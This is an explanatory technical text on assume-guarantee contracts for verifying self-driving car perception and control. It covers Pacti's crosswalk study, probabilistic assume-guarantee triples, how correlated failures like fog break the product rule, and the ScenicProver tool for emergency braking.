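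1. The input of the whole is i and its output is o′. The signal o is internal, so it must disappear from the contract.
2. The second buffer needs o ≤ 1. Since the first guarantees o ≤ i, it is enough to require i ≤ 1.
3. The requirement i ≤ 1 makes i ≤ 2 redundant, so Pacti removes the latter.
4. From o ≤ i and o′ ≤ o it follows that o′ ≤ i.

The result is the contract (i ≤ 1, o′ ≤ i). Dropping o makes this contract slightly less general than the exact formula. For example, if the input is 1.5 and the first buffer happens to output 0.75, the second buffer can handle that value, but Pacti's contract does not cover the case.

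A companion example shows the quotient. The whole system should accept i ≤ 1 and guarantee o′ ≤ 2i + 1. An existing part accepts i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ 2i. The missing part receives only o and must produce o′. Because i is at most 1, the missing part may assume o ≤ 2. The existing part's guarantee also means that i is at least o/2, so the system's limit of 2i + 1 is at least o + 1. The missing part therefore stays within that limit for any allowed i if it keeps o′ ≤ o + 1. Pacti returns this contract, (o ≤ 2, o′ ≤ o + 1).

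The restrictions exclude some designs, because Pacti cannot compose two components that feed each other if their assumptions constrain the signals they exchange. A self-driving car has such a loop, since what it perceives determines how it moves, and its movement changes what it perceives next. In the crosswalk study, this loop is inside the Markov chain, so the contracts form a simple sequence from distance to detection rate to satisfaction probability.

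Requirements that are not linear have to be rewritten. In another case study, Incer and colleagues plan the moves of five robots on a grid. To keep two robots in different cells, the sum of their horizontal and vertical distances must be at least 1, which is not a linear inequality, so it has to be split into four linear alternatives. Despite these limits, *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* applies the tool to two engineering problems, a spacecraft rendezvous and the thermal management of an aircraft.

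### The crosswalk system contract

The contract for the whole car has one input, the distance d to the crosswalk, and three outputs. These are the satisfaction probabilities for a pedestrian, another object and an empty crosswalk. The contract assumes 1 ≤ d ≤ 10 and guarantees:

- P ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d) for a pedestrian
- P ≥ 0.8(1 − 0.1d) for another object
- P ≥ 0.95(1 − 0.1d) for an empty crosswalk

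These numbers are from the 2023 preprint, and *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* repeats them. In the 2024 journal version, Incer and colleagues changed the title and described their algorithms as "practical" instead of "scalable".

The required probabilities fall quickly with distance:

| Distance d | Pedestrian | Object | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.72 | 0.855 |
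| 5 | 0.495 | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At d = 5, a car that fails to stop for half of all pedestrians still meets the contract. At d = 10 the contract requires nothing, so even a car that ignores pedestrians would meet it. According to the chapter, the designers deliberately allow the probability to drop when the vehicle is far away. A real requirement could hardly drop to zero, because the distant car will reach the crosswalk too, so the numbers are best read as a demonstration of the method.

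The meaning of d is also unclear. The satisfaction probability describes an entire run, during which the distance shrinks, so d is presumably the distance at the start. The contracts then use a single detection rate for the whole run, which assumes that the detector performs equally well all the way to the crosswalk. That assumption is cautious if detection improves on approach and optimistic if it gets worse.

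### Fitting the controller contracts

The controller contracts must relate the detection rate to the satisfaction probability. Incer and colleagues take the probability from the Markov chain of the previous section. It depends mainly on the detection rate of the class in question, but also on what the detector reports when it is wrong. They deal with this second influence by sampling:

1. Fix a detection rate, TP (for "true positive rate").
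2. Choose several ways of dividing the remaining probability between the two wrong reports.
3. Build the chain for each and compute the satisfaction probability P.
4. Repeat this for other detection rates.
5. Use a linear program to find the tightest straight line that lies on or below all the resulting points.

For the car in the earlier two-step example, a detection rate of 0.8 gives P = 0.64 if every wrong report is "empty" and P = 0.80 if every wrong report is "object". A line that must hold for every detector can therefore be no higher than 0.64 at TP = 0.8.

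The study derives three contracts. The last two columns, computed from the lines, give the guaranteed probability at the lowest detection rate each contract allows and at perfect detection.

| Class at the crosswalk | Assumption | Guarantee | At the lowest rate | At TP = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | TP ≥ 0.6 | P ≥ 1.58·TP − 0.622 | 0.326 | 0.958 |
| Object | TP ≥ 0.3 | P ≥ 0.068·TP + 0.93 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
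| Empty | TP ≥ 0.6 | P ≥ 0.2·TP + 0.799 | 0.919 | 0.999 |

Only the pedestrian line is steep, with one extra percentage point of detection adding about 1.6 points to the guaranteed probability of stopping. For objects, the same improvement adds less than a tenth of a point. Much of this difference comes from the controllers, which do not stop the car when an object is mistaken for an empty crosswalk, so many errors on objects do no harm.

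The preprint then merges the three contracts into one for the whole controller, while the thesis chapter composes them. The choice does not change the inequalities here, because no controller's output is another's input. Composition fits Pacti's algorithms better, because they merge only contracts with identical inputs and outputs, and each of these contracts has a different probability as its output. To merge them, an engineer would first have to list all the variables in each contract.

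Either way, the combined contract needs all three assumptions to hold. If a detector recognises only half of all empty crosswalks, the guarantee for pedestrians is lost too, even though that rate doesn't affect a car facing a pedestrian. Conjunction would avoid this, but it joins the assumptions with "or", so they can't be written as a list of requirements that must all hold.

### The requirement on the detector

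Dividing the system contract by the controller contract gives the detector's contract. Its input is the distance and its outputs are the three detection rates. Pacti keeps the system's assumption, 1 ≤ d ≤ 10, and then has to remove the satisfaction probabilities, because they are neither inputs nor outputs of the detector.

For pedestrians, the system needs P to be at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), and the controller guarantees only that P is at least 1.58·TP − 0.622. The detector must therefore make the controller's lower limit reach the system's:

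0.99(1 − 0.1d) ≤ 1.58·TP − 0.622

Solving for TP gives TP ≥ (1.612 − 0.099d) / 1.58, which the study rounds to TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d. The detector must also guarantee the controller's assumption that TP ≥ 0.6, just as the warehouse had to meet the courier's weight limit.

| Distance d | Required P | 1.02 − 0.063d | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
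| 10 | 0 | 0.390 | 0.600 |

The sloping bound falls below 0.6 at a distance of about 6.7, and beyond that the required rate stays at the floor of 0.6. At d = 10 the detector still needs a rate of 0.6, although the system contract requires nothing of the car there. The floor is the lower end of the range the researchers sampled. A detector with a rate of 0.55 may be adequate at that distance, but the controller contract does not cover it.

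For the other two classes, only the floors matter. At an object detection rate of 0.3, the controller contract already guarantees a probability of 0.95, and the system never needs more than 0.72. At a rate of 0.6 for an empty crosswalk, it guarantees 0.919, and the system never needs more than 0.855. The preprint also lists a sloping bound for the empty crosswalk, 0.75 − 0.474d, which is at most 0.276 in the permitted range. It therefore has no effect, and the chapter omits it.

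The detection team can now work without the car model. It runs its detector on a test set, computes the confusion matrix and compares three rates with the contract. If the detector passes and the controller contracts are right, the car meets its requirement. Incer and colleagues write that the test lets one conclude "whether" the stack will do so, which is too strong, because the car may still meet its requirement when the detector fails the test. With a maximum speed of 1, for example, the car's probability of stopping for a pedestrian equals the detection rate. A detection rate of 0.891 would be enough for that car at d = 1, but the contract requires 0.957.

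### PointPillars against the contract

The nuScenes counts allow a rough test of the contract, which the study does not attempt. PointPillars recognised about 64% of the pedestrians within 10 metres. The contract does not name its units of distance, but if one unit is a metre, as one cell is elsewhere in the chapter, the contract's range matches this distance band.

The detector falls far short of the required detection rate of 0.957 at 1 metre and still misses the required 0.705 at 5 metres. It meets the requirement only from about 6.1 metres, where the required rate falls to 0.64. This limit also depends on how detections are counted. Using the rate of 0.72 for propositions over the whole band would lower it to about 4.8 metres, and using the rate of 0.65 for car-width patches would lower it to about 5.9 metres.

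The requirements at these distances are easy to meet. With a detection rate of 0.64, the controller contract guarantees only about a 0.38 probability that the car stops for a pedestrian. The detector still passes at 7 metres because the system contract requires only 0.30 there. It fails at 1 metre, where the required probability is closer to what a passenger would expect.

The trial is also coarse because the measured rate pools all distances from 1 to 10 metres, and the detector may perform differently at 2 metres than at 9. Its rate for objects, 0.90, is well above the minimum of 0.3. The counts give no usable rate for an empty crosswalk.

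### Probabilities as ordinary variables

This derivation uses the laws of probability only to compute the satisfaction probabilities from the Markov chains. Under the contract definition, a behaviour is one combination of a distance, three detection rates and three satisfaction probabilities, and it either meets the inequalities or does not.

Pacti treats P and TP as ordinary numbers, as the 1.02 in the detector's contract shows. If the system contract allowed d = 0, the detector would need a detection rate of at least 1.02. Pacti would identify this requirement as impossible only if someone added the inequality TP ≤ 1. The study avoids the problem by starting at d = 1.

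Pacti also cannot multiply probabilities in the contracts, because a product of two variables is not linear. Suppose a trip passes two crosswalks with pedestrians, and the car handles each correctly with probability 0.891, independently of the other. It handles both correctly with probability 0.891 × 0.891, or about 0.794. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of handling each crosswalk correctly, Pacti can instead use the lower bound P₁ + P₂ − 1, which is linear and holds even if the two events are not independent. Here the bound is 0.782, close to the product. Over 10 crosswalks, the product would be about 0.32, but the corresponding linear bound is negative and therefore useless.

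Treating probabilities this way allows the existing theory and software to be used without change. However, it does not cover a component that satisfies its contract only most of the time. Such a component needs a contract that holds with a stated probability.

### How far to trust the fitted lines

The quotient is only as reliable as the controller contracts used to compute it. Pacti's own steps have proofs, but the line 1.58·TP − 0.622 and the other two do not. They are fits to computed samples and, according to the preprint, apply only to the sampled range of detection rates. Even inside that range, a line can be too high for several reasons.

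Gaps between sampled detection rates are the least serious problem. For the two-step car, the lowest satisfaction probability is TP², which is 0.624 at TP = 0.79. The study's pedestrian line gives 0.626 there, so it would be slightly too high for this car, although samples at 0.74 and 0.84 would not reveal the error. A finer grid shrinks the error quickly, and a small safety margin would cover it.

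A bigger problem is that the controller contracts do not mention the car's speed, and the preprint does not state which initial and maximum speeds the fitted lines are for. The car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 has no room to spare. If the detection rate is 0.9 and every wrong report is "empty", all ten reports have to be right, so this car stops with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The pedestrian contract guarantees 0.80, so it must be for a car with an easier start, and that condition belongs among its assumptions.

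The most serious gap is in the kinds of error the samples contain. The object contract covers any detector that recognises at least 30 per cent of objects, whatever it reports for the rest. Such a detector could report 30 per cent of objects correctly and mistake the other 70 per cent for pedestrians. The contract would still guarantee that the car passes the object correctly with probability 0.95, which is hard to believe when 70 per cent of the reports would require the car to stop.

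The pedestrian contract shows that it cannot be true. The car reacts only to the detector's reports, so it treats this object exactly as it would treat a pedestrian whom the detector recognises at a rate of 0.7 and otherwise reports as an object. For such a pedestrian, the contract guarantees that the car stops with probability at least 1.58 × 0.7 − 0.622 = 0.484. The car must stop just as often for the object, so it can pass correctly with probability at most 0.516. (This uses the pedestrian requirement of the 2021 study, under which a car cannot comply by jumping over the stopping cell.) The two contracts therefore cannot both hold for the same car under every way of dividing the errors.

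The fault carries over to the detector's contract. The hypothetical detector meets the requirement on objects, TP ≥ 0.3, at every distance. But at d = 1 the system contract requires the car to pass objects correctly with probability 0.72, and this car either falls short of that or violates the pedestrian contract that the derivation relies on.

PointPillars almost never mistakes a nearby object for a pedestrian, and the samples presumably also contained mostly realistic errors. But a contract has to state what it relies on, and a supplier who sees only the three detection rates has no reason to avoid this error. A simple fix is to add the rate at which the detector mistakes objects for pedestrians as another variable, with an upper limit.

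The straight lines also limit how strict a requirement one can derive. With perfect detection, a car that has enough room should always stop for a pedestrian, but the pedestrian line reaches only 0.958, so one cannot use it to derive a detection rate that makes the car stop 99 per cent of the time. Deriving such a rate requires a line that fits closely near TP = 1. For the two-step car, 2·TP − 1 works because it never exceeds TP² and equals it at TP = 1. With this line, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most one in a million requires a detector that misses at most one report in two million.

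For a model this small, an engineer could use an exact formula instead of fitting. Model checkers such as Storm can leave the error rates as unknowns and return the satisfaction probability as a formula in them. The engineer could then look for the worst division of errors at each detection rate and prove that a line lies below the formula over the whole range. The inequalities given to Pacti would have the same form as before but would no longer depend on the choice of samples.

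## Contracts that hold with a stated probability

The crosswalk contracts set a minimum detection rate, which a detector either reaches or does not. Other researchers have developed theories in which a component may satisfy its contract only with some probability. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, base theirs on a statement with two probabilities:

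*If A holds with probability at least pA, the component ensures G with probability at least pG.*

The contract is a triple, ⟨A⟩≥pA M ⟨G⟩≥pG, where M is the component, A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. The components are probabilistic automata, which are much like Markov decision processes but are built to be combined. Each step has an action label. Two automata take a step together if both have its label, and otherwise they move separately. A strategy resolves any choice the model leaves open, such as which component moves next. The triple holds if every strategy that gives A a probability of at least pA also gives G a probability of at least pG.

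One example consists of a sensor and a device. When the sensor detects a fault, it should send a warning and then a shutdown signal, but with probability 0.2 it skips the warning. The device always powers down correctly after a warning, and with probability 0.9 without one. The assumption A is that the warning comes before the shutdown signal, and the guarantee G is that the device never fails. The sensor ensures A with probability 0.8. The device then ensures G with probability 0.98, because it fails only if the warning is missing (0.2) and it then powers down incorrectly (0.1). Counting every missing warning as a failure would give only 0.8.

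The 0.98 covers all runs, including those without a warning. It is not the probability of G given A, which is 1 in this example.

### The proof rule

The simplest rule combines two components, M₁ and M₂:

1. M₁ ensures A with probability at least pA, whatever its surroundings do.
2. If A holds with probability at least pA, M₂ ensures G with probability at least pG.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together ensure G with probability at least pG.

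Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the rule asymmetric because it makes an assumption about only one component. Its two side conditions are that A may contain only actions of M₁, and that G may contain only actions of M₂ or actions that appear in A.

These conditions matter because the proof restricts any strategy for the whole system to one component, which preserves the probability of a property of that component's actions. A therefore has the same probability in M₁ alone as in the whole system. If A included an action that M₁ takes no part in, checking M₁ alone could not establish A's probability.

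In the 2010 paper, A and G must be safety properties, meaning that any run that violates one does so at a definite step. "The car never enters an occupied crosswalk" is a safety property, but "the car eventually arrives" is not. *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) extended the rule to "eventually" properties and to expected totals such as time or energy used. For these, the rule requires every component to keep taking steps forever.

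Applying the rule repeatedly covers a chain of components. A circular version of the rule handles two components that depend on each other, as a car's perception and motion do. For example, a controller might always slow down near crosswalks. The lower speed might make the detector reliable enough for the controller to stop for pedestrians with the required probability. The reasoning starts from something the controller does unconditionally, so it is not truly circular.

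*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) corrects a gap in the definition behind the safety rule. The 2013 paper counts a run as safe only if the actions that the property mentions form an infinite sequence. A run that stops performing those actions therefore counts as a violation, even if nothing bad has happened. The 2025 paper gives two small automata that satisfy both premises with probability 1, but for which the conclusion, under the literal definition, has probability 0 under one strategy. The rule works as intended once the definition also admits finite sequences.

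### Checking a triple

Ordinary model checking is enough for the first premise. To check the second, the program looks for a counterexample, a strategy under which A holds with probability at least pA and G fails with probability greater than 1 − pG. This is a task for multi-objective model checking, which determines whether a single strategy can meet several probability bounds at once. For safety properties, it works as follows:

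1. Turn A and G into finite automata that enter an error state as soon as a run violates the property.
2. If A mentions actions that M₂ lacks, add them to M₂ as steps that leave its state unchanged.
3. Combine M₂ with both automata, so that each state records whether the run has violated A or G.
4. Use a linear program to find out whether a counterexample exists.

The triple holds if no way of resolving the combined model's nondeterministic choices satisfies the assumption A with at least its stated probability but the guarantee with less than its stated probability. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the combined model. The automaton for A replaces M₁ in that model, so if it is much smaller than M₁, the check can be much faster than one on the full system.

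In the sensor example, the device's model does not specify whether a warning arrives before the shutdown signal. If the warning arrives first with probability y, then A holds with probability y and the device fails with probability 0.1(1 − y). When y is at least 0.8, the highest failure probability is 0.02. A check of the device without this assumption must allow for y = 0, which gives a failure probability of 0.1.

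For any pA, the same calculation gives a best possible guarantee of pG = 0.9 + 0.1·pA. An engineer can also solve for pA. If the system must be safe with probability 0.97, pA must be at least 0.7, so the sensor may skip the warning with probability at most 0.3. (The 2013 paper prints this last inequality the wrong way round.) Like Pacti's quotient, this turns a requirement on the system into a requirement on one component. This linear formula is exact for the model, whereas the crosswalk study fitted its lines to samples.

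### Choosing the assumption

How tight the guarantee is depends on which detector behaviors A restricts. With a detection rate of 0.9 and independent errors, the two-step car from the crosswalk example receives two correct reports with probability 0.81. If A is "both reports are right", the best guarantee that the car stops is also 0.81. But if all the detector's wrong reports are "object", the car stops with probability 0.9, because only the second report matters. The triple gives a lower figure because A does not restrict what the detector reports when it is wrong, so the checker has to use the worst case.

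Two more specific assumptions recover the 0.9: the second report is right with probability at least 0.9, and no report is ever "empty". The 2010 paper has a version of the rule for several assumptions.

An assumption about whole runs also does not require errors to be independent. The guarantee of 0.81 holds for any detector that gets both reports right with that probability, even if its errors tend to cluster. Establishing the 0.81 still requires tests on sequences of frames, because a confusion matrix counts single frames and cannot show how errors cluster.

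### Results on two protocols

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on two network protocols. The first is a randomised consensus algorithm, in which several processes agree on a value using a shared coin-flipping protocol in each round. The second, Zeroconf, lets a new device choose a network address after sending probes to check whether the address is taken. The table shows some of the 2010 results, from a computer with 2 GB of memory. For the consensus algorithm, an error means that the processes fail to decide by the given round. For Zeroconf, it means that the device takes an address already in use or misses its deadline. K is a parameter of the coin protocol.

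| Model | States in full model | Time, full model | Time, by parts | Error probability, full model | Upper bound, by parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 2 processes, 3 rounds, K = 2 | 5,158 | 1.6 s | 0.9 s | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, 3 rounds, K = 2 | 1,418,545 | 18,971 s | 29.6 s | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds, K = 2 | 150,487,585 | 78,955 s | 376.1 s | 0.052 | 0.052 |
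| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds, K = 20 | 2,028,200,209 | out of memory | 471.9 s | none | 0.0006 |
| Zeroconf, 2 probes | 91,041 | 39.0 s | 9.3 s | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1,892,952 | 592.2 s | 107.6 s | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zeroconf with deadline, 2 probes | 665,567 | 46.3 s | 89.0 s | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

For consensus, the method cut one calculation from almost 22 hours to about six minutes, and it lost no precision wherever a result from the full model was available for comparison. It also handled a model with two billion states that the ordinary check could not.

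The Zeroconf bounds are valid but much looser than the consensus bounds. With eight probes, the bound is about 9,500 times the true error probability. Going from two probes to four cuts the true probability from 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, but the bound stays at 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, so an engineer who saw only the bound would conclude that the extra probes were useless. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the values as generally good, which fits the consensus results better than the Zeroconf results.

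Splitting the system does not always save time. In the 2013 experiments, on a faster computer, computing the probability that Zeroconf terminates with two probes took 15.3 seconds by parts and 1.4 seconds on the full model. Solving the linear programs takes most of the time and limits how large a model the method can handle.

The researchers also had to write every assumption by hand, using their knowledge of the protocols. Later work uses learning algorithms to generate some safety assumptions. In 2013, it was still an open question which systems always have a suitable assumption.

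### When the probabilities are unknown

A detector's error rate can change with the weather or a software update, so Mertens and colleagues let the probabilities in a model depend on unknown parameters. For example, a step might have probability p and its alternative 1 − p. A triple holds on a region (a set of parameter values) if it holds for every value in the region.

The proof rules also apply over regions. If M₁ meets the first premise on region R₁ and M₂ meets the second on region R₂, the conclusion holds where the regions overlap. In one example, a sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. Under that assumption, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8. Given the channel's guarantee, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. If all three statements hold throughout a region, the 0.7 guarantee holds there for the whole system.

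The overlap can be smaller than the region where the system is actually safe. In another example, with parameters p and q, reasoning by parts proves the requirement for p up to 0.1, while the full system meets it for p up to 0.25. Both results hold for every q.

Verifying a system one part at a time is especially attractive here because parameters make verification much harder. A program can often check a parameter-free model in polynomial time, but once a model has parameters, even deciding whether any values meet a requirement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

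The 2025 paper also adds a rule about monotonicity. If raising a parameter never lowers the probability of the required behaviour in either component under any strategy, it never lowers that probability in the combined system. For a detection rate between 0.90 and 0.99, an engineer would then need to check only 0.90. The rule does not cover ranges that include a rate of exactly 1, because the proof requires the same steps to be possible throughout the range, and perfect detection removes the error steps from the model.

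The paper develops the theory only. Its authors leave the implementation and case studies to future work.

### Stochastic and probabilistic contracts

The triples have no separate operation for refinement, but their definition provides one kind, because a component that satisfies a triple also satisfies it with a higher pA or a lower pG. Other theories start from contracts and add probability to them.

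One such theory is the stochastic contracts that Nuzzo and colleagues published in 2019, which Nuzzo (2024) summarises in *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, a project poster. Nuzzo and colleagues write assumptions and guarantees in stochastic signal temporal logic, a formal language for random signals that take real values in real time. It can express requirements such as "the braking distance stays below 20 metres with probability at least 0.99". A component either meets this requirement or does not, so engineers can treat it like any other guarantee. The poster lists formulas for composition, conjunction and refinement. The composition formula matches the one given earlier if we first widen each guarantee to include all behaviours outside its assumption. A component that guarantees 0.999 refines a contract that requires 0.99, as long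 as the component assumes no more than the contract does.

Suppose one contract guarantees that the detector finds a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99, and another that the brakes respond with probability at least 0.99. The composed contract guarantees both statements, but the probability that both events happen may be below 0.99.

Hampus and Nyberg set out a general theory of contracts for systems with inputs and outputs, with or without probability. They also develop a probabilistic version based on traces, which record how a system behaves over time. This version allows continuous time and continuous states, so a modeller does not have to divide the road into cells. They provide a deductive system, a set of rules for proving that the contracts of the parts together fulfil the contract of the whole.

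In an earlier attempt, Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay (2010) proposed probabilistic contracts with operations such as refinement. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, Delahaye et al. used models that allow fewer open choices than probabilistic automata and did not consider a practical implementation.

### Combining ten modules

Suppose a system works only if all its parts work, and part i works with probability pᵢ. The probability that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Therefore

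P(all parts work) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)

For two parts, this is the bound P₁ + P₂ − 1 from the two-crosswalk trip, and it holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the probability is exactly the product of the pᵢ. For ten modules that each work with probability 0.99, the results are:

| How the failures are related | Probability that all ten work |
|---|---|
| Unknown | at least 0.900 |
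| Independent | 0.904 |
| All ten always fail together | 0.990 |

Assuming independence raises the bound by less than half a percentage point here. The gain is even smaller when failures are rarer, so a safety case for a chain of reliable modules usually doesn't need the assumption. The difference is large only when the failure probabilities have a substantial sum. For 100 modules that each meet their contract with probability 0.99, the bound is 0 without independence and 0.37 with it.

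The product of the modules' success probabilities can also be valid without independence if each probability is conditional on the earlier modules having worked. A team would then have to measure the planner's success rate on only the scenes that perception gets right.

Independence matters much more for backups. Suppose a car has two detectors, each of which misses a pedestrian with probability 0.01, and the car stops if either detector finds her. If the misses are independent, the probability that both detectors miss her is 0.0001. If nothing is known about how the misses are related, that probability could be as high as 0.01, in which case the second detector adds nothing.

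Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a rule for this case. If one component ensures G₁ with probability at least p₁ and the other ensures G₂ with probability at least p₂, the probability that at least one guarantee holds is at least p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. For the two detectors, the bound is 0.9999. The rule applies only if the components share no actions, which makes their random choices independent.

### Why fog breaks the product rule

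Suppose that one trip in ten is foggy. In fog each module fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and in clear weather it never fails. Averaged over all trips, each module still works with probability 0.99, so a test that ignored the weather would give the same result as before. The combined probabilities are different:

| Event | Product rule | With fog |
|---|---|---|
| All ten modules work | 0.904 | 0.935 |
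| Two out of two detectors miss the pedestrian | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Three out of three detectors miss her | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

The product rule fails because one module's failure makes another's more likely. If the first detector misses the pedestrian, there must be fog, so the probability that the second also misses her rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

For the chain of ten modules, the product is too low because fog concentrates the failures in a few trips and leaves more trips without any. This error is cautious, but on a foggy trip all ten modules work with a probability of only 0.35, far below the average of 0.935. For the backups, the error is dangerous. Two detectors both miss the pedestrian ten times as often as the product rule predicts, and three all miss her a hundred times as often.

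In a model with probabilistic automata, fog could be an action that affects both detectors. The detectors would then share an action, so the rule for independent components would not apply. If the modeller leaves fog out, the rule applies and the proof is correct for the model, but it does not hold for real roads, where fog can affect both detectors.

One remedy is to calculate separately for each kind of weather and then average the results, as in the last column of the table. This works only if weather is the only shared cause. Two detectors trained on the same images, for example, may miss the same unusual pedestrians even on a clear day.

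### Applications so far

Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied their triples to the two protocols, and Mertens and colleagues worked through small examples. Neither group analysed an autonomy stack.

Nuzzo's poster comes closer. It presents software that constructs assurance cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, and reports a run on the ArduCopter, a small rotorcraft. It also sketches a driving system with separate sensing and planning parts and limits on their failure probabilities, but reports no results for it. For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the poster describes "robustness contracts", which guarantee without using probabilities that a small perception error causes only a small error in the output.

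Hampus and Nyberg illustrate their deductive system with automatic emergency braking, which has to sense an obstacle, decide and brake. This is the closest example in these works to a full autonomy stack. They describe the example as industrially inspired, so it is probably a simplified model rather than a production system.

Protocols probably came first partly because their designers specify the random choices, so the probabilities in the model are known. A neural-network detector has no comparable model to use as M₁, but an engineer could still use the asymmetric rule by replacing its first premise with test results. The tests would estimate how often the detector satisfies A over whole drives, and a model checker would verify the second premise on a model of the planner and the car. The conclusion would be only as certain as the estimate of pA.

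## Combining simulation tests, proofs and supplier guarantees

The crosswalk car is simple enough to model as a Markov chain, but a car in moving traffic, with neural networks in several modules, has far too many states to list with their probabilities. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) points out that exact methods also require an explicit model of the system, which opaque learned components do not provide. Engineers can instead use statistical model checking, which replaces the exact computation with sampled runs in a simulator.

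*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, 2025) notes that simulation takes less computation than probabilistic model checking but gives a different type of guarantee. The model checker Storm computes the probability that a model satisfies its specification, whereas sampling gives a lower bound on that probability that holds with a stated confidence. If n runs all succeed, the bound at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 1 − 6.9/n, so 1,000 successful runs show a probability of at least 99.3 per cent. Showing at the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about 6.9 million runs without a failure.

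Contracts can reduce the amount of simulation needed, because a team then has to simulate only what it cannot prove and its suppliers do not guarantee. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines simulation tests, proofs and supplier guarantees.

### Describing the car and its surroundings

In ScenicProver, the user describes the environment as a program in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language. The program defines a distribution over traffic scenes. For example, it might draw the weather and the width of the car in front at random. The tool samples a scene and a simulator plays it forward, producing a trace that records the environment and the system at every step.

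The user divides the system into components. Each has declared inputs and outputs, such as the sensor values it reads and the actions it takes. A component can be a few lines of arithmetic or a neural network that nobody can inspect. Components can contain other components, so a whole car is also a component.

The contracts use a version of linear temporal logic for finite runs. Their basic statements can be any Scenic expression, and they can compare a quantity's current value with its value one step later. One example in the paper requires the speed at each step to be at most the speed at the next. The paper describes this as a car that never accelerates, but the formula means that the car never slows down.

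ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence that a component satisfies its contract:

- Simulation tests. The tool runs sampled scenes, counts the runs that satisfy the contract and computes a lower bound with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of bounding a probability from a count of successes.
- Proofs. The user writes a proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. A valid proof covers every possible run, so it counts as probability 1. The proofs can handle only a small part of Scenic, mainly arithmetic with functions such as minimum and maximum.
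- Assumptions. The user states that a contract holds with a given probability and confidence, for example because a sensor's manufacturer guarantees it.

The tool then produces an assurance case that traces the final figure back to the tests, proofs and assumptions behind it.

### Rules for probability and confidence

Every piece of evidence has a probability p and a confidence c. The probability is about runs of the car, while the confidence is about the evidence. A confidence of 99.9 per cent means that the method would return too high a bound at most once in a thousand repetitions. Vin and colleagues prove a rule for each operation on contracts:

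| Operation | Probability of the result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | p | c |
| Composition, conjunction, merging | p₁ + p₂ − 1 | c₁c₂ |
| Weak merge | a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₂ | c₁c₂ |

In the last row, a is the probability that the first contract's assumption holds, and p₂ applies to the runs in which it does not.

The lower bound p₁ + p₂ − 1 holds whether or not failures are independent, but multiplying the confidences requires independent evidence. The difference is small at high confidence. Two results at 99.9 per cent give 99.8001 per cent if they are independent and at least 99.8 per cent if they are not. Neither figure covers errors in the simulator, because each confidence applies only to the simulated car. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

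The weak merge is a new operation that combines two contracts for the same component under different conditions, such as clear weather and rain. Ordinary merging would require both assumptions to hold, which is impossible when they contradict each other. The weak merge needs only one of them to hold, and it ensures only that at least one of the two guarantees holds. If a sensor is accurate to 0.1 metres in clear weather and to 0.5 metres in rain, the merged contract guarantees accuracy to 0.5 metres. The operation works best when both contracts make the same guarantee.

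Combining proofs with simulation tests also saves simulation time. Suppose a team has proved the contract for clear weather. When the tool samples a scene with clear weather, it counts the scene as a success without simulating it. Otherwise, it runs the simulation. This works whenever the tool can tell from the starting scene whether the proof applies.

### Automatic emergency braking

In the main case study, a regulator requires that a car keep a minimum distance from the car in front in a given share of cases, with a given confidence. The study sets the distance at 5 metres. The car has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, each of which estimates the distance, and a filter that passes on the median of the three. The argument for the car's safety has these steps:

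1. The radar's supplier guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser's supplier guarantees the same in weather without rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee.
2. A Lean proof establishes what the median filter computes. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the truth, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. With readings of 20.05, 19.95 and 3 metres, for instance, the filter returns 19.95.
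3. The distance estimate is therefore accurate behind a wide car in clear weather. These conditions cover about 35 per cent of the scenes, and the tool does not simulate them.
4. The tool spends the whole test budget on the other 65 per cent.
5. A second Lean proof shows that the controller brakes fully whenever the estimated distance falls below a danger threshold.
6. The researchers assume that full braking slows the car by a set amount per step, with a probability of 99 per cent and a confidence of 99.9 per cent. They also assume that the speedometer is accurate.
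7. A final proof shows that these contracts together keep the car more than 5 metres from the one in front.

The last step also relies on the assumptions that the car starts from rest at a sufficient distance and that neither car's speed exceeds 5.4, which is about 19 km/h if the unit is metres per second.

Vin and colleagues compare this analysis with one that tests the distance estimate in all conditions without using the supplier guarantees. The table shows the lower bound, at 99.8 per cent confidence, on the probability that the car keeps its distance.

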